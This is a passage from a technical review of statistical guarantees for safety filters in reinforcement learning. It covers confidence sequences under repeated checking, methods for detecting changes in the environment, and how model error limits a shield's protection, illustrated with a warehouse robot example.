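The Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson guarantees hold for one interval at a sample size fixed in advance. Software that learns online recomputes the interval after each batch of data and acts on the latest version.

A simple version of the problem arises if the warehouse operators hold a trial of 59 crossings every month and open the short route after the first trial without a fall. If the true risk of a fall is 5% per crossing, each trial has a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of twelve monthly trials passes is 45%.

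When software recomputes an estimate from all the data collected so far, successive estimates share data, so their errors are correlated. The chance that at least one interval has missed the true value still grows with each update. If the software computes a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, and the estimates are roughly normally distributed, at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value about 19% of the time.

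Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier work on a closely related problem. Statistical model checking uses samples to estimate the highest probability with which any policy can reach a goal. The usual program collects samples, infers an interval MDP and computes lower and upper bounds on that probability. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more samples and repeats the process, using the full error rate δ in each round. The round in which it stops depends on the data, so statisticians call it a data-dependent stopping time. The earlier proofs assumed that the final interval was no more likely to be wrong than one computed at a preset sample size.

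Kueffner and colleagues show how badly this can go with a two-step MDP. The first step succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second step always succeeds, so the probability of reaching the goal is p. Suppose the program has plenty of data on the first step but so little on the second that its range for that step's success probability is still 0 to 1. Multiplying the two ranges gives a range from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the range for the first step. If the program stops once this final range is narrower than p, it stops when U falls below p, and the range then excludes the true probability.

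A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that such a moment comes. Let p̂ₙ be the observed frequency after n tosses and σ the standard deviation of a single toss. With probability 1, the error |p̂ₙ − p| keeps returning to sizes close to

σ√(2 log log n / n)

An ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the estimation error repeatedly reaches a size proportional to √(log log n / n). Since log log n grows without limit, the error repeatedly exceeds the interval's half-width. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for all the common intervals, the probability that the interval contains p at every sample size is zero for some values of p and any small enough δ.

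The theorem gives little indication of when the failure occurs. For a fair coin and a Hoeffding interval with δ = 0.05, the expression above overtakes the half-width only after about 2 × 10¹⁷ tosses. Misses can happen much earlier, but they aren't guaranteed to. Kueffner and colleagues report finding no case in which the existing programs reliably fail with Hoeffding intervals, which they attribute to the intervals being so wide. They also cite earlier work showing that stopping rules based on Clopper–Pearson intervals exceed the stated error rate for some settings. The flaw invalidates the earlier proofs, but there is much less evidence that it has produced wrong answers in practice.

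Kueffner and colleagues list six earlier works that reuse the whole error budget, including the one by Suilen and colleagues. They know of only one earlier method that divides the budget correctly, which Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019, but its code had a bug in the division.

The same arithmetic applies to a shield. In the version of their method with Hoeffding intervals, Brorholt and colleagues set δ = 0.1 and by default re-estimate the model every 1,000 episodes. Taken alone, each interval MDP has at most a 10% chance of excluding the true model. Over ten recomputations, the union bound on the chance that at least one excludes it is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The real chance is probably far lower, but it is no longer guaranteed to be at most 10%.

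### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with probability at least 1 − δ all contain the true value. Ordinary confidence intervals each contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, but the probability that all of them do can be lower. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

Such a sequence is valid at any stopping time, whatever rule the software uses to choose it. Conversely, if intervals are valid under every stopping rule, they are valid under the rule "stop at the first wrong interval", so the probability that the sequence ever contains a wrong interval must be small. *Confidence Horizons* (2026), a paper on sequential statistics, makes the same distinction between intervals that stay valid when an analyst keeps recomputing them and uses the data to decide when to stop, and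 intervals that do not.

Using a confidence sequence matters for a safety filter even if the bound is computed only at the end of the month. The filter uses earlier falls to decide whether the robot crosses, so the number of crossings isn't fixed in advance, and a confidence sequence stays valid for any number of crossings.

The simplest construction divides δ among the recomputations. If operators know there will be exactly ten, each can use δ/10. When δ = 0.1, this makes a Hoeffding interval for a single unknown probability 33% wider than one that uses the full δ. If there is no known end, the shares must shrink so that their infinite sum is at most δ. Giving the i-th recomputation 6δ/(π²i²) meets this condition and, for the same δ, makes the tenth interval 64% wider than one that uses the full δ.

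If the shares shrink too fast, the interval may never become narrow enough to be useful. Suppose each recomputation gets half the previous share and follows another 100 crossings. The smaller shares then cancel the benefit of the extra data, and the half-width never drops below 5.9 percentage points. A robust filter with a 5% limit would block the crossing forever, even if the robot never fell. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs for any constant batch size when the shares shrink exponentially. Ashok and colleagues avoided it by doubling the batch size each time.

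More efficient constructions use the overlap between successive data sets. One of them relies on imaginary bets. For each candidate value q, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that p = q. Before each crossing, the gambler predicts the probability of a fall. Afterwards, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability the prediction gave to what happened, divided by the probability under q:

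M(q) = product over all crossings of (predicted probability of the outcome / its probability under q)

If q is the true risk, the bets are fair, so the gambler gains nothing on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The software therefore discards every q for which the money has reached 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

For example, suppose q is 8% and the gambler always predicts 2%. A safe crossing multiplies the money by 0.98/0.92, about 1.065, and a fall multiplies it by 0.02/0.08, which is 0.25. With δ = 0.05 the target is 20, so 48 safe crossings in a row rule out a risk of 8%. One fall cancels the gain from about 22 safe crossings. In practice the software bases each prediction on the record so far, so that the interval keeps shrinking.

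Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula that needs no such bookkeeping. For outcomes of 0 or 1, its half-width after n observations is:

0.85 √((log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ)) / n)

The table compares four bounds at δ = 0.05. The betting sequence in the last row predicts a fall with probability (falls so far + 1) / (crossings so far + 2).

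| Bound | Range after 2 falls in 100 crossings | Crossings until the upper end is below 5%, at a steady 2% | Valid under repeated checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 15.6% | about 2,050 | no |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.2% to 7.0% | just over 200 | no |
| Howard and colleagues' formula | 0 to 22.0% | about 4,900 | yes |
| Betting sequence | 0.03% to 11.3% | about 600 | yes |

The betting sequence stays valid however often it is checked, yet it is narrower than the ordinary Hoeffding interval, so the choice of bound can affect width more than the allowance for repeated checking does. Howard and colleagues recommend their formula only where simplicity is essential. Their best numerical method gives intervals at most twice as wide as a standard interval for a fixed sample size, over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude.

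No confidence sequence can be the narrowest at every sample size. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that the law of the iterated logarithm prevents the width from shrinking faster than √(log log n / n). A sequence that is tighter for large samples must also be looser for small ones, because the total error probability δ is shared across all sample sizes. Engineers can tune some sequences for the sample size at which they expect to make a decision.

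### How many samples the new methods save

Kueffner and colleagues divide the error rate among the actions in each state, then run a separate confidence sequence for each action. Their program can therefore update its bounds after any sample and direct later samples towards the actions that matter. Their most efficient method, ValueTest, applies the betting idea to all of an action's next-state probabilities together, so it doesn't have to split δ between the possible next states.

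The paper compares 20 methods on standard model-checking problems, with ten runs for each combination of problem and method. A method's score is how many times more samples it needed, on average, than the best method for each problem. ValueTest scored 1.3, and the paper's corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' method scored 50. These scores are the basis for the paper's statement that the new program needs about 50 times fewer samples on average.

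Only part of that saving comes from better intervals. Other versions of the older program that also divided the error rate correctly, but used smaller batches, scored between about 6 and 23. With a Clopper–Pearson interval and exponentially shrinking shares of δ, the older program scored 19 and the new one scored 1.6, so much of the gain came from updating and steering continuously. The averages also depend on the choice to count runs that exceeded the two-minute limit as twice the worst result.

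The program could restart a simulation at will and explore unsafe states. A robot behind a safety filter can do neither, so the factor of 50 does not directly apply to it, though the guarantee still applies if its assumptions hold.

### What the bounds assume

The methods in this section generally require a list of the possible next states for each action. Data alone cannot establish that this list is complete, because an outcome that has never occurred may still be possible. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails is enough to distinguish the two cases.

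Over a limited period, data can still bound the probability of an unlisted danger. If 1,000 crossings pass without a particular kind of accident, its probability per crossing is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But at 0.3% per crossing, the accident has a 95% chance of happening at least once in the next 1,000 crossings. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that guarantees for unlimited operation are impossible in general without more information.

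One remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, any given possible outcome has less than a 5% chance of staying unseen through 299 crossings. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a related test, which rules out any further outcome of at least 1% once the lower bounds for the observed outcomes add up to more than 99%. The test uses part of the allowed error rate. Kueffner and colleagues note that chemists often know such minimum rates for reactions, while for error rates it can be easier to list the possible outcomes than to bound their probabilities. The minimum is hardest to justify for rare accidents, which may be what the filter is meant to prevent.

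The other main assumption is that the environment is stationary. A confidence sequence remains valid however often the software checks the data, but only for a single, unchanging p. Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. Suilen and colleagues' linearly updating intervals can adapt to such changes but have no comparable guarantee.

Suppose the robot has fallen 200 times in 10,000 crossings, which puts the upper end of Howard and colleagues' interval at 4.1%. Then somebody waxes the floor, and the risk rises to 8%. If falls occur at that rate, a robust filter using the full record will keep the short route open for about 2,200 more crossings, during which the robot will fall nearly 180 times. The bound remains valid throughout for the average risk over all crossings so far, but by then that average is only about 3%, while the risk on the next crossing is 8%.

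## Learning when the environment itself changes

After a change, old data hold back a plain estimate as well as a confidence bound. Suppose the warehouse robot has fallen 20 times in 1,000 crossings of the short route when the waxing raises the true risk from 2% to 8%. After m more crossings, the estimate from the whole record is, on average:

(20 + 0.08m) / (1,000 + m)

This estimate rises above the filter's 5% limit only after about 1,000 more crossings, during which the robot falls about 80 times. A robot with 10,000 old crossings at the same old fall rate would need another 10,000 crossings and would fall about 800 times. The longer record made the estimate of the old risk more accurate, but it makes the estimate of the new risk worse because the new crossings have more old data to outweigh.

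The software can't treat every bad run as a sign that the floor has changed, though. Even on a dry floor with a 2% risk of a fall per crossing, about one in 20 runs of 100 crossings contains five or more falls.

### Windows and discounting

A sliding window uses only the latest W observations. With W = 200, each new crossing replaces the oldest one, and the estimate passes 5% after about 100 new crossings with 8 falls. The small window also makes the estimate less certain, since the Hoeffding half-width is 9.6 percentage points for 200 crossings, compared with 4.3 for 1,000. A robust filter using the 200-crossing bound would never open the short route, because even a window with no falls leaves a risk of 9.6% possible.

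A window of 50 reacts after about 25 crossings and 2 falls, but on a dry floor its estimate is above 5% about 8% of the time. With a window of 200, this happens only 0.25% of the time. But even when all 200 crossings come from the waxed floor, the longer window's estimate is at or below 5% about 7% of the time.

Discounting lets old data fade gradually. The software keeps a weighted number of falls F and a weighted number of crossings N, and multiplies both by a factor β, slightly below 1, before adding each new crossing:

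F ← βF + x, N ← βN + 1

Here x is 1 for a fall and 0 for a safe crossing, and the estimate is F/N. With β = 0.995, the total weight levels off at 1/(1 − β) = 200, and the estimate passes 5% after about 138 crossings and 11 falls. An estimate from a window of the last 400 crossings would have about the same random variation but would take 200 crossings to pass 5%. However, 400 crossings after the change, data from before the change still carry 13% of the weight, while the window would contain none.

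Gajane, Ortner and Auer applied windows to MDPs with changing transitions and rewards in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2018). Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu showed in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) that a window can produce a model of an environment that never existed. Their example has two states with two actions in each. At any time, one action moves the agent to the other state and the other does nothing, but the environment occasionally swaps the two. If the agent happens to keep choosing whichever action currently does nothing, the window fills with failed attempts for both actions. For a window of length W, the estimated model then implies that changing state takes about W/4 steps, although one step was always enough.

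Cheung and colleagues address this by widening the ranges around the estimated transition probabilities by an extra margin η. Their agent plans for the best case within those ranges, so the margin lets it plan as if moving between states were easy, even when the estimates suggest otherwise. The same margin would make a robust safety filter stricter and an optimistic one more permissive.

### Detecting a change and starting again

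A window discards good data even when nothing has changed. Change detection keeps all the data until a test finds a change, then discards it and starts again. Many such tests derive from CUSUM, which Page published in 1954.

Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, use a version that tries every way of splitting the record since the last restart into an earlier and a later part. For a split with a observations before it and b after it, the test computes:

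D = (1/σ) √(ab / (a + b)) × |earlier average − later average|

Here σ is a known bound on the noise. The algorithm restarts if the largest D reaches a threshold, which rises slowly as the record grows. Detecting a shift takes a number of observations roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a shift of 3 points takes about four times as many as a shift of 6.

A missed change makes the next one harder to find. Suppose the test misses the waxing, so the record combines 1,000 crossings at 2% risk with 500 at 8%, for an average of 4%. If a carpenter then puts up a rail that lowers the risk to 4%, the averages before and after the rail are equal, and splitting the record there doesn't reveal the change. Gafni and colleagues call this endogenous confounding, because the algorithm causes it by failing to discard old data.

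They argue that an algorithm should not try to detect every change, since a small or brief one adds little to the total squared error. They prove that this error grows at most in proportion to σ²(c + 1) log T over T observations with c changes, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The proof requires no minimum size or spacing for the changes.

A change that barely affects squared error can still matter to a safety filter. For the robot, σ = 0.5 covers any yes-or-no outcome, and with a false-alarm setting of 0.05 the threshold is about 7.1 when the waxing happens. On average data, D for the jump from 2% to 8% never exceeds 3.8, however long the robot continues, so the jump goes undetected. Missing it adds only 0.0036 to the squared error at each crossing, but the jump raises the risk above the filter's limit.

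A test designed for yes-or-no outcomes does better. It compares the probability of the record under a single fall rate with its probability under two rates, one before and one after the best split. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses a test of this kind, which raises an alarm when the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities exceeds log(n^(3/2)/δ) for n observations and a false-alarm setting δ. With δ = 0.05, it would detect the waxing after about 470 crossings and 37 falls.

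DARLING is a wrapper that adds change detection to an existing learning algorithm. For each action in each state at each step of an episode, it keeps a separate record of the rewards and, for each possible next state, a record of ones and zeros showing whether the agent moved there. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode in which the agent picks actions at random. Only the change-detection tests use the results of these episodes. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING resets the learning algorithm and empties all the records.

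Probing is necessary because a good agent rarely tries actions that look poor, so it may not notice when one of them changes. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, makes the same point about bandits, which are MDPs with a single state. Less noise means the agent needs fewer samples to estimate rewards, but it must still check on options that may have improved while it wasn't using them. The robot at the stairwell can check only by crossing, so it cannot learn that the wax has worn off if the filter blocks the route. If random probing bypasses the filter, the robot may fall.

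Some systems can detect changes in their environment using data from normal operation. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (2026) studies controllers that hold a system's output steady. When such a controller is well tuned, only unavoidable noise remains in the output, so extra variation indicates a change. The method covers only changes that cause this extra variation.

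Restarts can also be less drastic. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) modifies an algorithm that resets its action scores to the highest possible value on a fixed schedule. A partial restart raises each score only by the most that the best achievable reward could have changed, given a known limit on change in the environment. An adaptive restart happens only when relearning looks likely to bring more reward than continuing. In two simulated environments, these changes cut the reward lost by 74% and 91%.

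### Inferring a hidden condition

If the floor alternates between dry and waxed, restarting each time discards records that will soon be useful again. The software can instead treat the floor's condition as a hidden variable, with a separate transition model for each value, and infer which model currently applies.

Suppose the risk of falling is 2% per crossing on a dry floor and 8% on a waxed one, and the software starts with a 1% probability that the floor is waxed. By Bayes' rule, each fall multiplies the odds of wax by 0.08/0.02 = 4, and each safe crossing multiplies them by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.94. Four falls in 15 crossings raise the probability of wax from 1% to 56%. Before each crossing, the software also allows a small chance that the floor's condition has just switched, so that the probability doesn't get stuck near 0 or 1. Ignoring that chance, the predicted risk on a waxed floor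 passes 5% after about 87 crossings and 7 falls.

This is fast because the software already has a model of the waxed floor. If a broken step raised the risk to 30%, neither model would be right, and the predicted risk could never exceed 8%. RL-CD, a 2006 method that Nonaka and colleagues describe, addresses this by scoring the predictions of several models and creating a new one when necessary.

The table compares the methods on the jump from 2% to 8%, after 1,000 crossings on a dry floor. The figures are for average data.

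| Method | New crossings before it reacts | Falls by then | Data it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 1,000 | 80 | Everything |
| Window of 200 | 100 | 8 | Last 200 crossings |
| Window of 50 | 25 | 2 | Last 50 crossings |
| Discounting, β = 0.995 | 138 | 11 | Everything, with fading weight |
| Yes-or-no change test | 470 | 37 | Everything since the last alarm |
| Two known conditions | 87 | 7 | A separate model for each condition |

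### Variation budgets and regret

To choose a window length, engineers need some idea of how much the environment will change. A variation budget is a limit on the total change over T steps. Cheung and colleagues use one budget for rewards and one for transitions:

B_r = Σₜ max |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)|

B_p = Σₜ max Σ |pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − pₜ(s′ | s, a)|

Each maximum is over all states and actions, and the inner sum in the second formula is over the next states s′. The waxing uses 0.12 of the transition budget, because the probability of a fall rises by 0.06 and the probability of a safe crossing drops by 0.06. Sixty separate rises of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of a fall would use the same amount, so the budget covers both jumps and gradual drift. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) extends the idea to continuous states by adding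 up the distances between successive dynamics functions.

Theorists judge the methods by dynamic regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always following the best policy for the current environment. Cheung and colleagues prove that their window method with widened ranges has a regret of at most

D (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. D is the longest average time the agent could need to get from one state to another by the fastest policy. If the budgets stay fixed, the bound on the average loss per step halves whenever T grows sixteenfold. The best window gets longer as T grows and shorter as the budgets grow.

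The proof assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a robot that breaks when it falls. Regret also counts a fall as lost reward, which additional successful deliveries can offset.

When the budgets are unknown, Cheung and colleagues divide time into blocks and use a second learning algorithm to choose each block's window length and extra margin. This algorithm favours settings that earned more reward in earlier blocks, and the regret bound has the same form. This trial and error is reasonable in online advertising, one of the paper's suggested applications, but at the stairwell some trials would use a window that is too long.

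In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) aimed for a better bound without knowing about the changes in advance. Their algorithm, MASTER, schedules copies of an ordinary learning algorithm with different durations and always follows the shortest one active. Short copies are meant to catch large changes quickly, and long ones to catch small changes eventually. If the rewards no longer fit the copies' predictions, MASTER restarts. For L − 1 changes of total size Δ, its regret bound grows as the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring less important terms. Fixed windows, fixed discounting and scheduled restarts had at best achieved L^(1/3)T^(2/3), even when L was known. For MDPs without episodes, MASTER still needs some prior knowledge to achieve the full result.

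Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated the constants that such bounds omit. They proved that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm unless the planned run is at least 1.24 billion steps long. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than T in T steps, so MASTER's bound guarantees nothing for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, where it exceeds T. In bandit simulations, restarts triggered by standard change detection worked better than MASTER. The study focused on restarts partly because of Papadimitriou and Peng's lower bound on the computation needed to update a solution, but that bound is no longer supported.

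In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in MASTER's proof that they do not believe can be fixed. The proof computes the probabilities of randomly scheduled events after conditioning on something that changes them. In *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Touati and Vincent had already corrected an error in another published analysis, of sliding windows for bandits whose rewards depend linearly on known features. The correction worsened the bound from T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

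For abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm's regret is at least proportional to √(SAH³NT), for N changes over T episodes of H steps. DARLING matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing N. This result requires changes to be far enough apart to detect and random actions to reach every state often enough. The experiments, which almost always violated these conditions, covered ten simulated environments with 50,000 episodes each and, in the hardest setting, an average of 659 changes. DARLING earned more reward than the competing algorithms in every test with abrupt changes.

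A policy that doesn't know the budget must sometimes perform worse than one that does. For noise-free bandits with A options, Zhang proves that no single policy can match the best rates for all budgets at once. The resulting loss grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4).

### Linearly updating intervals

The methods so far mostly decide which data to keep. Suilen and colleagues instead adjust the weight of earlier data according to how well they fit the new data. For each possible next state, their method stores an interval from l to u and a strength range from n_low to n_high, which says how many observations the interval is worth. If the next state occurs k times in a new batch of N trials, the updated bounds are:

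l′ = (n·l + k) / (n + N)

u′ = (n·u + k) / (n + N)

If the new data agree with the old interval, n is set to n_high, which gives the old interval more weight. If they conflict with it, n is set to n_low, which gives the new data more weight. The lower bounds of all next states use n_low if any observed frequency falls below its interval, and the upper bounds use n_low if any observed frequency falls above its interval. The software then adds N to both strengths.

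Suilen and colleagues start with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10. Suppose the robot falls twice in its first 100 crossings. The observed frequency of 2% lies inside the interval, so n is the larger strength, 10. The new interval for the risk of a fall runs from (0.001 + 2)/110 to (9.999 + 2)/110, or about 1.8% to 10.9%. Both strengths rise by 100, to 105 and 110.

Suppose oil leaks onto the floor and the robot falls 20 times in the next 100 crossings. The frequency of 20% is above the old interval, so n = 105, and the new interval is 10.7% to 15.3%. The interval has moved toward 20% but still excludes it. Eight falls in 100, the average on a waxed floor, would have agreed with the old interval and given a new one of 4.8% to 9.5%.

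As Suilen and colleagues describe, the intervals can widen again after a conflict, but only if there are three or more possible next states. With two, the rule as printed can only move and narrow the interval. For example, if the two outcomes are a fall and a safe crossing, then whenever falls are too frequent for their interval, safe crossings are too rare for theirs, so both bounds switch to n_low together.

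The distinction between agreement and conflict also fades as data accumulate, because strengths of 5 and 10 grow to, say, 1,005 and 1,010, which are practically the same. For changing environments, Suilen and colleagues therefore cap both strengths, which makes old data lose weight with every batch, as discounting does. After 1,000 crossings with 20 falls, the interval is 2.0–3.0%. If the next 100 crossings bring 8 falls, the uncapped method moves the interval only to 2.5–3.4%. With the strengths capped at 50 and 100, it moves to 6.0–6.3%, and a filter with a 5% limit closes the route.

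Suilen and colleagues tested the method on a chain of 30 states, where the agent has to reach the far end in as few steps as possible. One action moves it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action has these probabilities reversed, and a third makes both results equally likely. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs through the chain, they swapped the probabilities, so the best action became the worst. The best policy takes about 70 steps on average, and an agent that kept to it after the swap would need more than 10³⁷.

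They repeated each experiment 100 times with three different caps, and compared the method with estimates based on the posterior mode and with UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with ranges. The comparison methods had similar caps on their priors. Only the linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change, and lower caps made recovery faster. The agent also needed some random exploration, because without it the agent might rarely try the action that had become the best.

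The experiment measured how good the chosen policies were, not whether the intervals contained the true probabilities. In the chain, the agent only has to find the best action, whereas a safety filter has to determine whether a risk exceeds a limit.

Linearly updating intervals have no guaranteed probability of containing the true values at any given time, although without a cap they converge on those values if the environment never changes. Their width shrinks as 1/N, while the typical error of an estimate shrinks only as 1/√N. With the same starting interval and a constant 2% risk, a single batch of 10,000 crossings would give an interval containing the true value only about a quarter of the time. After the waxing, the capped interval of 6.0% to 6.3% excludes the true risk of 8%.

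A guarantee about the changed environment needs enough data from after the change. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) addresses this problem for physical systems such as car brakes. Its models predict a set of possible behaviours, using an uncertainty set fitted to measurements. When new data arrive, the updated uncertainty set must contain the old one scaled by a factor λ. The engineer sets λ to 1 if the system has not changed, to 0 to discard the old data, or to a value in between to trust the old data partially.

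Lützow and colleagues enlarge the uncertainty set by a margin based on engineering judgement when the system has been modified but not measured since. They state that no statistical guarantee applies until there are enough new measurements. For a model with ten fitted parameters, their formula requires 199 new test runs to guarantee that the predictions cover a future run with an average probability of at least 95%.

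## Fixed and evolving models, and what an old filter still guarantees

A safety filter stays in force until somebody replaces it, even if the environment changes, for example because a cleaner waxes the floor. How much protection it still gives depends on how it works and how inaccurate its model now is.

### Computing a shield

Brorholt and colleagues compute their shield from the chance of staying safe over the next h steps. Let qₕ(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding unsafe states for h steps from state s. It is 0 if s is itself unsafe, and q₀(s) is 1 for every safe state. For safe states, the values for longer horizons follow from those for shorter ones:

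qₕ(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) qₕ₋₁(s′)

qₕ(s) = maxₐ qₕ(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible next states. If θ is the highest acceptable risk, the shield permits action a in state s when:

qₕ(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ

If no action passes this test, the shield permits the actions that come within a margin κ of the safest one:

qₕ(s, a) ≥ qₕ(s) − κ

The default settings are h = 100, θ = 5% and κ = 1 percentage point. For an interval MDP, the worst-case or best-case probabilities replace P̂.

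Suppose the warehouse robot can also use a narrow aisle that it shares with forklifts. Driving through takes 100 steps, and the robot cannot turn round. Each step it spends in the aisle, moving or not, carries a 0.05% risk of a collision. The chance of getting through without a collision is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%, so the total risk is 4.9% and the shield lets the robot in. At 0.15% per step, the total risk would be 13.9%, and the shield would keep it out.

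The fallback rule is necessary because permitted actions can have bad outcomes. An action with a 3% chance of starting an unstoppable skid passes the 5% test, but once the skid has begun, no action passes, and the shield still has to permit one.

### How risk builds up under a correct model

The calculation restarts at every step with a fresh 100-step horizon and leaves out the risks already taken. In the aisle, no course of action has more than a 4.9% risk over the next 100 steps, so the shield also permits the robot to stop there and keep waiting. A robot that waits for 1,000 steps has a 39% chance of a collision, even though every probability in the model is exact.

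Heck and colleagues found a similar weakness in another common kind of shield, which compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. One of their tests was a simulated power-management problem with a 5% limit on the overall risk and an agent that ignored safety. A shield that allowed any action within a fixed margin of the lowest risk blocked nothing, so the probability of failure stayed at 47.9%. Permitting only the safest actions cut that probability to zero, but the shield let through only 77% of the agent's choices.

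They also built a shield that takes the agent's history into account. At first it permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits some choices it had blocked, as long as the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In the same test, this shield held the risk to 4.7% and allowed 84% of the choices.

They use a small example to prove that no shield can both guarantee the limit and be maximally permissive, which means never interfering with a policy whose overall risk is acceptable. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an unsafe action that always ends in failure, and the limit on overall risk is 50%. A policy that takes the unsafe action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. A shield that allows the unsafe action in both rooms therefore can't guarantee the limit, and a shield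 that blocks it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy.

The two rooms also show why it is risky to replace a shield in the middle of an episode. Suppose the software revises the shield as soon as the agent proposes an action. In the left room it switches to a shield that permits recklessness only on the left, and in the right room to one that permits it only on the right. Either shield would be safe if kept for the whole episode, but switching between them lets the agent be reckless in both rooms. Heck and colleagues therefore update their shield only between episodes, though a robot that runs continuously may have no such break.

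### From model error to filter error

Those results assume exact knowledge of the MDP. With a learned model, the filter's error depends on the distance between the estimated and true probabilities. This distance is usually measured by total variation, which for one action in one state is half the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. If the estimated collision risk is 0.05% per step and the true risk is 0.15%, the total variation is 0.1 percentage points.

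Suppose no action's distribution is off by more than ε. Imagine running the model and the real environment side by side, from the same state and with the same policy. Two distributions that differ by ε share 1 − ε of their probability, so it is possible to pair their random outcomes so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. While the runs are together, the policy treats them alike. They stay together for all h steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ʰ, and only if they separate can one be safe and the other not. Therefore:

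|true probability of staying safe − estimated probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ʰ ≤ hε

Since this holds for every policy, it also holds for the best achievable probability, which the shield computes. In the aisle, hε is 10 percentage points, the tighter bound is 9.5, and the actual error is 9.1. Because of an error of 0.1 percentage points per step, the shield has let the robot into an aisle with almost three times the permitted risk.

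*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2025) extends the tighter bound to systems such as chemical reactions, where the timing of each transition is also random. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) applies the same reasoning to rewards. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. When every transition distribution is off by 0.01, the standard bound, known as the simulation lemma, limits the error in a policy's estimated value to 99. Lobel and Parr's bound limits it to about 50, and they prove that no tighter bound is possible.

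Keeping the error over 100 steps below one percentage point requires ε to be at most 0.01%. Even when a step can only succeed or fail, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low takes about 30,000 samples with no failures.

hε describes the worst case, in which the model is wrong at every step and always in the same direction. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives its version of the simulation lemma by writing the error in a policy's value as a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors, so errors in states the policy rarely visits add little. On the stairwell route only one step is risky, so an error of one point in p changes the risk of the trip by one point, not 100.

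The same bound can separate ignorance from change. Let ε_learn be the distance between the estimate and the environment as it was when the data came in, and ε_change the distance the environment has moved since. By the triangle inequality, the filter's error is at most:

h(ε_learn + ε_change)

More data from the old environment reduce ε_learn but do not limit ε_change. To limit ε_change, engineers need an assumption about how fast the environment can change, which also lets them calculate how long a filter stays valid. Suppose they want the true risk of permitted actions to stay below 5% and set the shield's own limit at 3%, leaving a margin of two percentage points. If ε_learn is at most 0.01%, estimation error uses up at most one point of that margin. If no distribution moves by more than 0.001 percentage points a day, change uses up at most another 0.1 points a day, so the filter stays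 valid for ten days. Waxing the floor by the stairwell would violate this assumption, because it moves one distribution by 6 points in an afternoon. The guarantee never covers actions that the shield permits only under the fallback rule.

### Four combinations of model and environment

| | What engineers can verify beforehand | Error that remains | What they must recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, stationary environment | The exact filter that will run | ε_learn, frozen with the model | Nothing, if the environment really is stationary |
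| Evolving model, stationary environment | The update procedure, but not each filter it will produce | ε_learn, which tends to shrink where new data arrive | Every new filter, and whether the system's current state is still in the safe set |
| Fixed model, changing environment | The exact filter, for a stated range of conditions | ε_learn plus a change that may keep growing | Whether conditions are still within that range |
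| Evolving model, changing environment | The update procedure, for a stated limit on the speed of change | A delay in following the change, plus the noise of a smaller sample | Every new filter, the current state, and the limit on change |

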